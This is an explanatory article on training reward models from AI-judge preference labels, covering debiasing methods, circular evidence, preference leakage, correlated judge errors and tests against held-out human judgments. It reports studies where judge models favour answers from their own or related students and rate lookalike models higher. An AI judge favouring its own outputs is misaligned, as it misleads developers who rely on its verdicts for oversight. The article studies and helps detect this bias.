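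Xia and colleagues prove that DDPO needs proportionally fewer human labels as the judge and people disagree less. However, they assume a limit on disagreement for each pair, and that limit can be small only if people are nearly unanimous about the pair. The theorem therefore guarantees little reduction in labels for questions that divide people 60–40.

Their other method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference model, without using the Bradley–Terry model. During training the policy keeps writing new answers, a judge compares them with the reference model's, and DIPO subtracts the judge's weighted average error on the human-labelled pairs. The remaining bias depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so if both are small, the bias is much smaller. Xia and colleagues also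 prove that DIPO is more precise than using human labels alone, but the proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, which isn't true of a judge that consistently favours long answers.

### Where the "human" labels came from

In most of the DDPO experiments, Xia and colleagues created the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random. They kept both the original and the "AI" label for a random 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained policy's output beat a comparison text. Where the paper reports results for two settings of output randomness, the table uses the lower one.

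| Task | Source of the "human" labels | Mixed labels, no correction | DDPO | All "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, no flipped labels | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the last row, a much smaller Qwen model supplied the "AI" labels, and the two models agreed on 62% of pairs. Models also scored the results on every task, so even the two rows with real human labels don't show whether people preferred the DDPO policy.

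Random flips only shrink preferences, so they are a strange test for a method meant to remove systematic bias. A smaller β might have recovered some of the lost performance, but the researchers used default settings throughout. More seriously, they didn't train a policy on the 20% of human labels alone. When the judge disagrees with people 40% of the time at random, the variance of its error is about 0.40, while the variance of a human yes-or-no label is never more than 0.25. By the logic of the worked example, the human labels alone might have done better than DDPO. Because the doubly labelled pairs were a random sample of the same data, these experiments didn't test the reweighting either.

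DIPO needs labels for answers that the policy writes during training. No person has seen these answers, so models supplied all of the "human" labels. For summaries and dialogue, the small Qwen3-1.7B stood in for people and also scored the results. In a further experiment on summaries, gpt-oss-20b stood in for people, and Qwen3-30B, which had filled that role in the DDPO test, was the unreliable annotator. DIPO beat its uncorrected counterpart in every comparison. A variant that gave extra weight to the trusted labels did better still, winning 77.6% of the time on summaries, against 71.7% for plain DIPO. One would expect this from the tuned correction when the judge is unreliable.

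Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did include the missing comparison in *DeDPO*, though for models that generate images. They started with 5,000 human-labelled pairs of images, kept 1,250 of the labels, and replaced the other 3,750 with labels from a model. One labeller was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. Another was CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, which agreed on only about half. The scores come from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

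| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP, corrected | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The SDXL results match the theory's prediction. Corrected Qwen labels were nearly as good as human ones, and CLIP's labels, which were no better than coin flips, neither helped nor hurt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, CLIP's labels helped as much as Qwen's. That improvement can't have come from information about people's preferences, but it may have come from the correction itself, which with these proportions quadruples the push on each human-labelled pair where the human and the model disagree.

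Increasing the number of Qwen's labels from about 4,000 to about 99,000 left the corrected score between 21.89 and 21.96, because the 1,250 human labels were the limiting factor. Pham and colleagues also tried using the policy's own predictions as labels. They warn that once the policy has learned the human labels, its predictions will match them and the correction will shrink to zero.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also compared images. It preferred those from the corrected SDXL model in about 57% of cases and those from the model trained entirely on human labels in roughly 30%. But the correction is meant to imitate training on human labels, not improve on it, and PickScore rated the two models as equal. Gemini's choices may therefore reflect its own preferences more than people's.

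### Guiding the judges with human examples

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to improve the generated labels themselves, instead of subtracting an average error. Its 40 million pairs came from public datasets, and in over 99% of them, models had written the prompts, the answers or both.

In the first of two stages, people labelled some of the pairs, and a reward model trained on labels from language-model judges predicted their choices. Wherever it was wrong or unsure, a search found similar pairs that still needed checking. Several language models then judged those pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this process eight times and collected about a million pairs.

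The second stage covered the remaining pairs without new human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels. They kept a pair if its original label matched this model's preference and also matched that of either the judges or the best reward model from the first stage. In all, they kept 26 million pairs. They also trained an experimental reward model after adding back some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

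Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the final dataset. These labels still made a large difference. In one round of the first stage, filtering with judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, human curation raised it by 2.3, and giving the judges human-labelled examples added 0.9. The gap widened over eight rounds, as the reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 79.0 with human guidance but only to 74.2 without it. Adding the reversed pairs raised the human-guided score to 83.0 but barely changed the unguided score.

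"Human" also needs qualification, because annotators could use search engines and leading chatbots, though they had to make the final decision themselves. For many factual questions, a model had already marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the differences between the data samples used in the comparison. Adding model-written guidelines raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full set of tools raised it to 3.2. The result supports having people work with models, but it provides little evidence about unaided human judgment.

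The same problem affects a comparison of labelling methods. On questions of taste, model judges given human guidance and examples matched the verified labels 84% of the time, compared with 76% for people without model assistance. The judges may have been more careful, but models had also helped produce the verified labels, which could have made those labels easier for other models to match.

Tests against people's choices were still encouraging. On an internal test set, the largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. It also predicted 77.3% of the Arena votes that Frick and colleagues had collected, while the first-generation Skywork model of the same size predicted 62.2%. Arena users weren't following the guidelines Skywork gave its annotators, so learning those guidelines can't fully explain this improvement.

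When the team asked people to check the second stage's decisions, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 71% and 60% when the team used two first-generation reward models as the filter. If the 86% agreement rate held throughout the final dataset, people would still disagree with more than 3 million of its labels, although some of that would be ordinary disagreement between people.

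### Values missing from the human labels

A correction that is accurate on average can still be useless for an uncommon kind of answer. If 1% of answers have some feature, only about 10 of 500 doubly labelled pairs will contain one answer with it and one without, and an estimate from 10 human labels has a margin of error of about ±31 percentage points. The much larger generated set can still teach the reward model a firm preference about that feature. A developer who cares about a rare but serious case, such as advice to someone in danger, needs to collect extra human labels for it and weight them accordingly.

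Debiasing also treats the human labels as correct. Pham and colleagues examined pairs on which Qwen and people disagreed, and found that Qwen tended to favour images in the style the prompt asked for, such as a painting. People often preferred photorealistic images, even ones that ignored part of the prompt. The correction would count Qwen's choices as errors and train the model towards photorealism. It also cannot correct mistakes that people and the judge share, because it relies on disagreements between them.

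Skywork's annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they couldn't tell which answer was better. Only about 6% of the pairs were highly controversial, and over 95% were in English. The developers acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences. In the second stage, a label that reflected such a preference would probably contradict the reward model trained on human-verified labels. The filter would then discard the pair, or the team might reverse its label and train on the majority's view.

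None of these methods can detect a group that is absent from the human data. Suppose some users want religious answers to questions about grief, but the annotators and the judge all prefer secular ones. The judge's measured error will be close to zero, and the margin of error will be narrow. That margin describes only the population the annotators came from, so more labels from the same people would narrow it further without revealing what the missing users want.

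## How can circular evidence be detected?

Evidence for a reward model is circular when it comes from a source that shares the errors of the model that generated the training preferences. If a judge model favours polished answers when it labels the training comparisons, a reward model that learns this bias will score higher on a test set labelled by the same judge. The overlap is easy to spot when one model labels both sets, but harder when the two labelling models have different names, or when another team built the test with help from a related model.

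### Tracing where the evidence came from

A developer can start by listing who or what wrote the answers, labelled them, filtered the labels, supplied the reward model's starting weights, built the benchmark and judged the final policy. For each step, the developer should ask whether anyone could have contradicted the generator. Someone who only wrote prompts never compared two answers, so their involvement can't expose a wrong label.

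An invented example shows how a chain without people can look well tested. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, most people prefer the plainer answer, while every available language model prefers the more polished one. On the other 90%, each model has a nine in ten chance of picking the answer most people prefer, and the models make their mistakes independently.

Model A writes the answers and labels the pairs. Model B labels them again, and the developer keeps only the pairs they agree on. The developer then trains a reward model, starting from model C's weights. Training averages out the scattered mistakes in the labels, but the preference for polish remains. The benchmark also contains only pairs that two models, D and E, label the same way. Model F then compares the new policy's answers with the old policy's.

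| Stage | What the developer sees | How often people would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's labels | No check yet | 81% |
| Labels that model B confirms | A and B agree on 84% of pairs | 87% |
| Reward model on the benchmark | 99% accuracy | 88% |
| New policy, judged by model F | F prefers its answers | Unknown |

Model B's check improves the labels only by removing independent mistakes. The shared preference for polish causes 53% of the wrong labels before filtering and 92% afterwards. The benchmark can't reveal these errors because its own labels are wrong on the same kind of pair. Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model can keep some of its base model's values, so Model C is unlikely to help either if it also favours polish.

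Parts of this chain exist in published work. LENS's gold reward model, for example, learned mostly from labels supplied by other models. *RewardBench 2* documents where its labels came from unusually well. For its 475 factuality questions, the developers had two language models judge each answer's accuracy, kept a label only when both agreed, and spot-checked the results. For the 495 questions about staying on topic, they had a language model alter the prompt and used answers to the altered prompt as the wrong answers. They checked this method but not every example. These two groups make up 52% of the questions and a third of the overall score. People verified every mathematics and safety example.

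Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested language-model judges on the original RewardBench rather than the newer one, because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied factuality labels for the newer one and the judges included models from the same families. Labels from a model related to the generator can still be correct, but a reward model would probably score well on them even if the generator and the benchmark had made the same mistake.

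Written records can also miss connections between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A developer therefore has to measure shared errors as well as trace the models' ancestry.

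### Preference leakage

One form of circularity arises when a model learns from a generator's text and a related model then judges it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this problem preference leakage. The judge gives the trained model, or student, a higher score because of style, format or wording that the student picked up from the generator. If J is a judge related to the generator, and J′ is an unrelated judge of similar ability, leakage means that

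$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_J(y\mid x)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[S_{J'}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where S is a judge's score for the student's answer y to prompt x.

The definition counts a generator and judge as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family. Models in the same family, such as two versions of GPT, have similar designs and overlapping training data.

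In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions without earlier instruction training so that the students wouldn't already have learned another model's style. Then they compared pairs of students trained on different models' answers, and had both of those models judge which student did better.

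Let W_ij be student i's win rate according to judge j, and W̄_i that student's average win rate across the two judges. The leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

On the 805 questions of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average of the two is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that student's average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When the students are fairly evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student.

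The table averages the scores from AlpacaEval 2.0 and a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard.

| Generators that judged their own students | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero don't rule out bias, because two judges with the same bias would also agree about the contest. A high score doesn't show which judge's choices are closer to people's. To find out, the researchers had three annotators compare the students' answers on 100 questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the annotators' choices, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

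Adding an intermediate student between the generator and the judge hardly helped. When a student trained on outputs from GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training data for a new student, the score was still 19.3% with the original prompts and 22.3% with different ones. The score fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the related models as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. However, the older models were probably less reliable judges, and random mistakes would also have brought their verdicts closer together.

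In the experiment most relevant to reward models, Li and colleagues had the generators label pairs of answers and trained the students on these labels with direct preference optimisation. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students imitated the generators' own answers. Labels therefore seem to pass on less of a generator's style than its answers do, although the study trained no separate reward models. Merely showing a student four example answers in its prompt produced no leakage.

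Leakage also shrank as the researchers replaced more of the generated training data with human-written text or answers from other models, but they found no safe threshold. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and tended to be slightly lower in larger student models. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

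Asking judges to identify their own students' answers did not expose the problem, because their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry recognisable traces.

Li and colleagues then tried several corrections on human-labelled comparisons that involved GPT-4's students. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a student than wrongly opposed one. This gap was 17.8 percentage points without correction and 18.3 when they told the judge to be impartial. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using its errors on similar held-out comparisons reduced the gap to 7.3 points, by far the largest improvement.

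### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Suppose two judges each pick the answer people prefer on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Now suppose they agree on 85%. Exactly one is wrong on the remaining 15%, so each is wrong alone on 7.5% of pairs. Since each is wrong on 30% overall, both must be wrong on 22.5%.

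The extra agreement makes a shared verdict less trustworthy. When the judges agree, their verdict is right 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but 74% of the time in the second case, which is only slightly better than one judge alone.

To compare error overlap between models of different accuracy, researchers have to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two judges' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and they are right or wrong together on a share c of the pairs, one measure is

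$$\kappa = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}, \qquad c_0=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

κ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges that always err together. In the example, κ is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions, where two models can be wrong in different ways, and to the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

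In the same study, all nine judges gave higher ratings to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. A judge that took no part in training can therefore still favour a model that resembles it. These results are correlations from questions with right answers, so the overlap between models could be larger or smaller on matters of taste.

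Kim and colleagues found comparable overlap on a larger scale. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, as did sharing a basic architecture, but accurate models overlapped more even when they shared neither. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably converge on them too.

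Kohli's experiment is a better guide to panels of judges because each item had labels from 100 people. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With k judges and an average error correlation ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges gave as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above about 2.6. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. People aren't fully independent by this measure either, since ten human labels were equivalent to between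 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench 2 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. When one was wrong, a given other model was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google models (0.40).

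Wrong benchmark labels may account for part of the correlation between judges' errors. If three judges erred independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the labels were wrong, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.33. All three would usually disagree with the wrong labels, and this would count as a shared error. A few wrong labels affect the correlation more when the judges are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation, but their judges were weaker and already disagreed with more than a third of the labels.

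Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look conclusive when it isn't. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but only 100 separate tests. In simulated evaluations on one category of questions, the difference between chosen and rejected answers was statistically significant 79% of the time when every vote was treated as independent, but 52% of the time when each pair was treated as one observation.

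*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) uses measurement theory to distinguish reliability, which random errors reduce, from validity, which systematic errors reduce. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with an established measure. This is good evidence only if the established measure is itself valid, and the paper argues that human ratings often aren't, because projects define qualities such as fluency inconsistently or not at all. Agreement between two judges is even weaker evidence unless someone has validated one of them separately.

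### Tests and what each one misses

The quickest test is to replace the judge with an unrelated one. If the reward model's advantage shrinks, part of it may have been circular. If the advantage remains, it could be real or come from a bias that both judges share. Coming from a different company is a poor indicator of a judge's independence, so a developer should choose the new judge by comparing its errors with the generator's on human-labelled pairs. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07.

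But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and random error can have the same effect as removing circularity. Suppose people prefer a new policy's answer in 70% of pairs. A judge that randomly gets 8% of pairs wrong would give the policy a win rate of about 67%, while one that gets 34% wrong would give it about 56%. The policy's apparent advantage would shrink even though neither judge was biased towards it.

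A more direct test for a known bias is to edit one feature of an answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery. If the benchmark's judge and the reward model both respond to the edit but people don't, the benchmark is rewarding the generator's bias. The test covers only the features someone thinks to edit, and without human judgments it can't show whether people share the preference.

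Editing the answers can also introduce another model. In *Preference Leakage*, Qwen3-8B rewrote the answers, which may now carry its traits. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same humorous or attractive style, and dropped it from their panel of reference judges for that experiment. To check that the meaning had survived, they compared numerical representations of the texts produced by another model. This check could easily miss a small but important change, such as a different dose of a medicine.

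Those rewrites were part of a study of self-preference. A high win rate for a judge's own answers may simply mean that they are better, so Chen and colleagues subtract the win rate that a "gold" judgment gives the same answers. They call the difference the DBG score. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, and b is the judge's bonus for its own answer, the score is meant to measure

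$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, giving them 52.3% of the wins when the gold judgment gave them 54.5%. Comparing its figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave them would have suggested self-preference. Bias scores were much higher for small models, with 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Rewriting both answers in the attractive style reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 18.7 to 7.2, which suggests that much of its apparent bias concerned style.

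A model can also get a large DBG score because it cannot judge, the problem that Roytburg and colleagues' control was meant to address. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time. If the model judges by guessing, it will pick them 50% of the time, and its DBG score will be 45 points, slightly more than the smallest model's 41.7.

The gold judgment is the more serious weakness because it combines the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The method assumes that their biases are small or cancel out, which the studies of shared errors give good reason to doubt. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a judge gives its own answer a bonus of 1 and so picks it 73% of the time. An unbiased judge would pick it 50% of the time, so the true score is 23 points. If the gold judges give the same style the same bonus, they will also pick that answer 73% of the time,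 and the measured score will be zero.

Chen and colleagues compared the gold judgment with people's choices on 100 pairs. The win rates were close, 66% and 63%, but people and the gold judges disagreed on 26 of the pairs, and most of those disagreements cancelled out in the average. With so few pairs, the difference between the win rates has a margin of error of about 10 points. This comparison supports using the method to find large biases, but it can't confirm a 2-point bias.

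Having people relabel some of the pairs can reveal errors that all the models share. It makes sense to start with the pairs on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's data, the panel's majority was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 items with any disagreement and on 9.1% of the 319 unanimous ones, so relabelling only the disagreements would have found about 251 of the 280 errors. But if a developer has already discarded the pairs on which judges disagree, as in the invented chain, every remaining error, including any caused by the preference for polish, is in a pair on which they agree.

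People therefore need to relabel a random sample of the agreed pairs as well. If they find no errors in 100 pairs, as many as 3% of the agreed labels could still be wrong. Whether that matters depends on where the errors fall, so it helps to sort any they find by topic and feature. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about an item, 51% of their mistakes were false labels of contradiction, although only 16.5% of items were contradictions. The relabellers should not see the models' verdicts or consult a chatbot, as Skywork's annotators could, because either could lead them to repeat the models' errors.

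## Which checks against held-out human judgments are adequate?

Human labels stop being independent evidence once a developer has used them to make a decision about the reward model, even if the model was never trained on them. Lee and colleagues, for example, picked their judge's prompt by its agreement with human labels, and Driss and colleagues used 3,000 human votes to weight their training comparisons. Both uses are sensible, but neither set of labels could then give an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen prompt or weights worked.

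### What "held out" has to exclude

Held-out labels should not have been used to write prompts, filter or weight comparisons, decide when to stop training, or choose between finished models. Using them for any of these purposes favours whatever happens to do well on those particular labels.

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a judge model, and with each one the judge would agree with people on 70% of all possible pairs. The developer scores each prompt on 100 labelled pairs. Chance typically moves each score by about 4.6 points, so if the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would look about 79% accurate on average. With 1,000 labelled pairs, it would look about 73% accurate. The judge repeats many of its mistakes across prompts, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score is still inflated. The same applies to picking the best of 20 saved versions of a reward model.

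The usual remedy for overfitting is to split the human labels before starting, use one part for all decisions, and test on the other part only once, at the end. Driss and colleagues noticed that their weights had begun to overfit only because they had a second set of votes.

If the same annotators label the training and test sets, a reward model can score well by learning their habits, so a stricter test uses new annotators as well as new pairs. Pairs that share a prompt should all go into either the training set or the test set. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that language models may have been trained on popular public datasets. A public benchmark that is absent from the reward model's own training data may therefore still have been used to train its base model or the judge.

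### Comparing a judge with each annotator

An agreement rate of 68% could be excellent or poor, depending on how often people agree with one another. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test therefore compares a judge with individual people. The test needs at least three annotators who label many of the same items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets one annotator aside, say Ana. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining annotators chose the judge's label and how many chose Ana's. Whichever of the two matches more annotators gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The judge's average over all n items is ρ_f and Ana's is ρ_h.

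The judge beats Ana if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(\rho_h - \rho_f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation, across items, of Ana's point minus the judge's. A sufficiently negative t means that the judge wins.

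The researcher then repeats this test for every other annotator. Each additional test gives the judge another chance to win by luck, so the researcher applies a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which makes each win harder. It keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins at or below 5%. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the other annotators better than Ana does on 20, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.80. With an allowance ε of 0.1, t is about −2.5 and the p-value is about 0.006. That is below the roughly 0.009 that the correction requires when the judge beats only one of three annotators, so the judge beats Ana. Without the allowance, the p-value would be 0.20 and the judge would not beat her, so the allowance strongly affects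 the result in a test of this size.

The test gets less information from choices between two answers. With three annotators, if the two other than Ana disagree about a pair, the judge and Ana each match exactly one of them, whatever they chose. Only pairs on which the other two agree can distinguish the judge from Ana.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. In nine of them, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbots' answers. GPT-4o matched the majority there on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. But each item had only about two labels on average, so "the remaining annotators" usually meant one person, and each expert labelled only about 82 items. The models may have failed as much because of sparse data as because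 they were poor judges.

### A version for labels from many people

In preference datasets, the same few people seldom label every item. Thousands of people vote on Arena, and most never see the same pairs. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) adapts the test to such data by substituting the judge for a random annotator on each item rather than for the same person throughout.

The AltRA-Test starts with items that have at least three human labels each. It draws a random sample of these items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each one. It measures the agreement among these labels, R_h, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and measures the agreement again, R_m. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For panels of three,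 the test then calculates

$$(R_m - R_h) + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

The second term is a margin that lets the judge increase disagreement by up to 10%. The procedure repeats the sampling hundreds of times, and the judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is easier to interpret as an agreement rate. In a panel of two people and a judge, two of the three pairings involve the judge, so if the judge uses each label about as often as people do, R_m − R_h is two thirds of the difference between judge–person agreement and person–person agreement. When two people agree on 70% of evenly balanced pairs, R_h is 0.4, and the judge must agree with a randomly chosen person on more than 65.5% of pairs, by enough to allow for sampling error.

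Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 compatible model-dataset pairings. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 pairings passed (35%). With each model's best prompting technique, 95 passed (47%). The second count is slightly too high, because their proof that false passes are rare assumes that the researcher fixed the prompt without looking at the test items, and choosing the best technique from the results breaks that assumption. If a model has a 5% chance of passing wrongly with each of five independent techniques, it has a 23% chance of passing wrongly with at least one.

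Whether a model passed depended heavily on the task. Every text model passed at estimating the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was. The verdicts were accurate on one image dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

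Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. That figure excludes models that failed with 300, so it understates how many items a developer needs. In simulations with four possible labels, a judge that was better than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. With two possible labels, as in a choice between two answers, it passed only 82% of the time with 200 items. For preferences, 200 to 300 pairs with three human labels each is a safer minimum than 100.

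### Why preference data is a hard case

People agreed much less about preferences than about most other things in the study. The table shows agreement among people, then agreement when Gemini 3.1 Pro with the standard prompt replaced one person in three.

| What people compared | Agreement among people | With Gemini in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, on a five-point scale (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
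| Generated images | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Web page designs | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Generated videos | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic voices | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In MultiPref, Gemini's choices matched a typical annotator's more closely than other annotators' choices did. But Llama 3.1 8B lowered the agreement from 0.28 to 0.12, a loss more than twice the margin.

The other rows mean very little. An agreement of 0.12 on an even two-way choice corresponds to two people agreeing 56% of the time. The margin widens as agreement falls, until even a judge that labels at random can pass. Such a judge reduces agreement by two thirds of R_h, which is less than the margin whenever R_h is below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. They recommend the test only when agreement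 is at least 0.2, or two people agreeing on at least 60% of evenly balanced pairs. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would narrowly meet that threshold, but the 56% agreement between Wu's participants and the same dataset's labels would not.

Both annotator tests also count whatever the annotators agree on as correct. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who tended to make the same mistake. A judge that was more accurate than the annotators passed every time if it shared their bias, but 91% of the time if it didn't. So for factual questions, a developer also needs labels from people with the time and knowledge to check the answers.

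### Testing groups separately

A judge can pass a check against held-out human judgments by matching the largest group of annotators. In simulations with two groups that held different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even when it did so accurately.

The simplest solution is to run the test separately on each group's labels. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. They defined 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with everyone's labels pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups, including that one.

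These failures were narrow, and requiring a judge to pass in all 13 groups is demanding. If the results were independent, a judge that should pass in every group, and has a 90% chance of passing in each, would pass all 13 only about a quarter of the time. A single narrow failure is a reason to collect more labels from that group before drawing a conclusion. It is also easy to make the reverse mistake, because a test with few labels can miss a real difference.

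A judge can also pass by being more uniform than people. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the judge raised the panel's agreement above the human level. Such a judge suits a developer who wants the most popular answer, but it would hide a 60–40 split in human judgments. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of the test that also fails a judge for raising agreement too much, but it needs far more data. With 300 items, a simulated judge exactly as noisy as the annotators passed it only 52% of the time.

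### Testing the reward model as well as its labeller

Even if the judge passes, a reward model trained on its labels may fail, so the developer should run the same test on both. The reward model's label for a pair is the answer it scores higher, and testing it requires no extra human labels.

If the judge passes and the reward model fails, the problem is in training, the base model or the choice of training pairs. The reward model can pass when the judge fails if the judge's mistakes are mostly random, since training averages them out. If both fail, the labels are the first thing to check. When a developer has built pairs so that one answer should be better, people can label a sample of them, and their labels can be compared with the built-in ones instead of a judge's.

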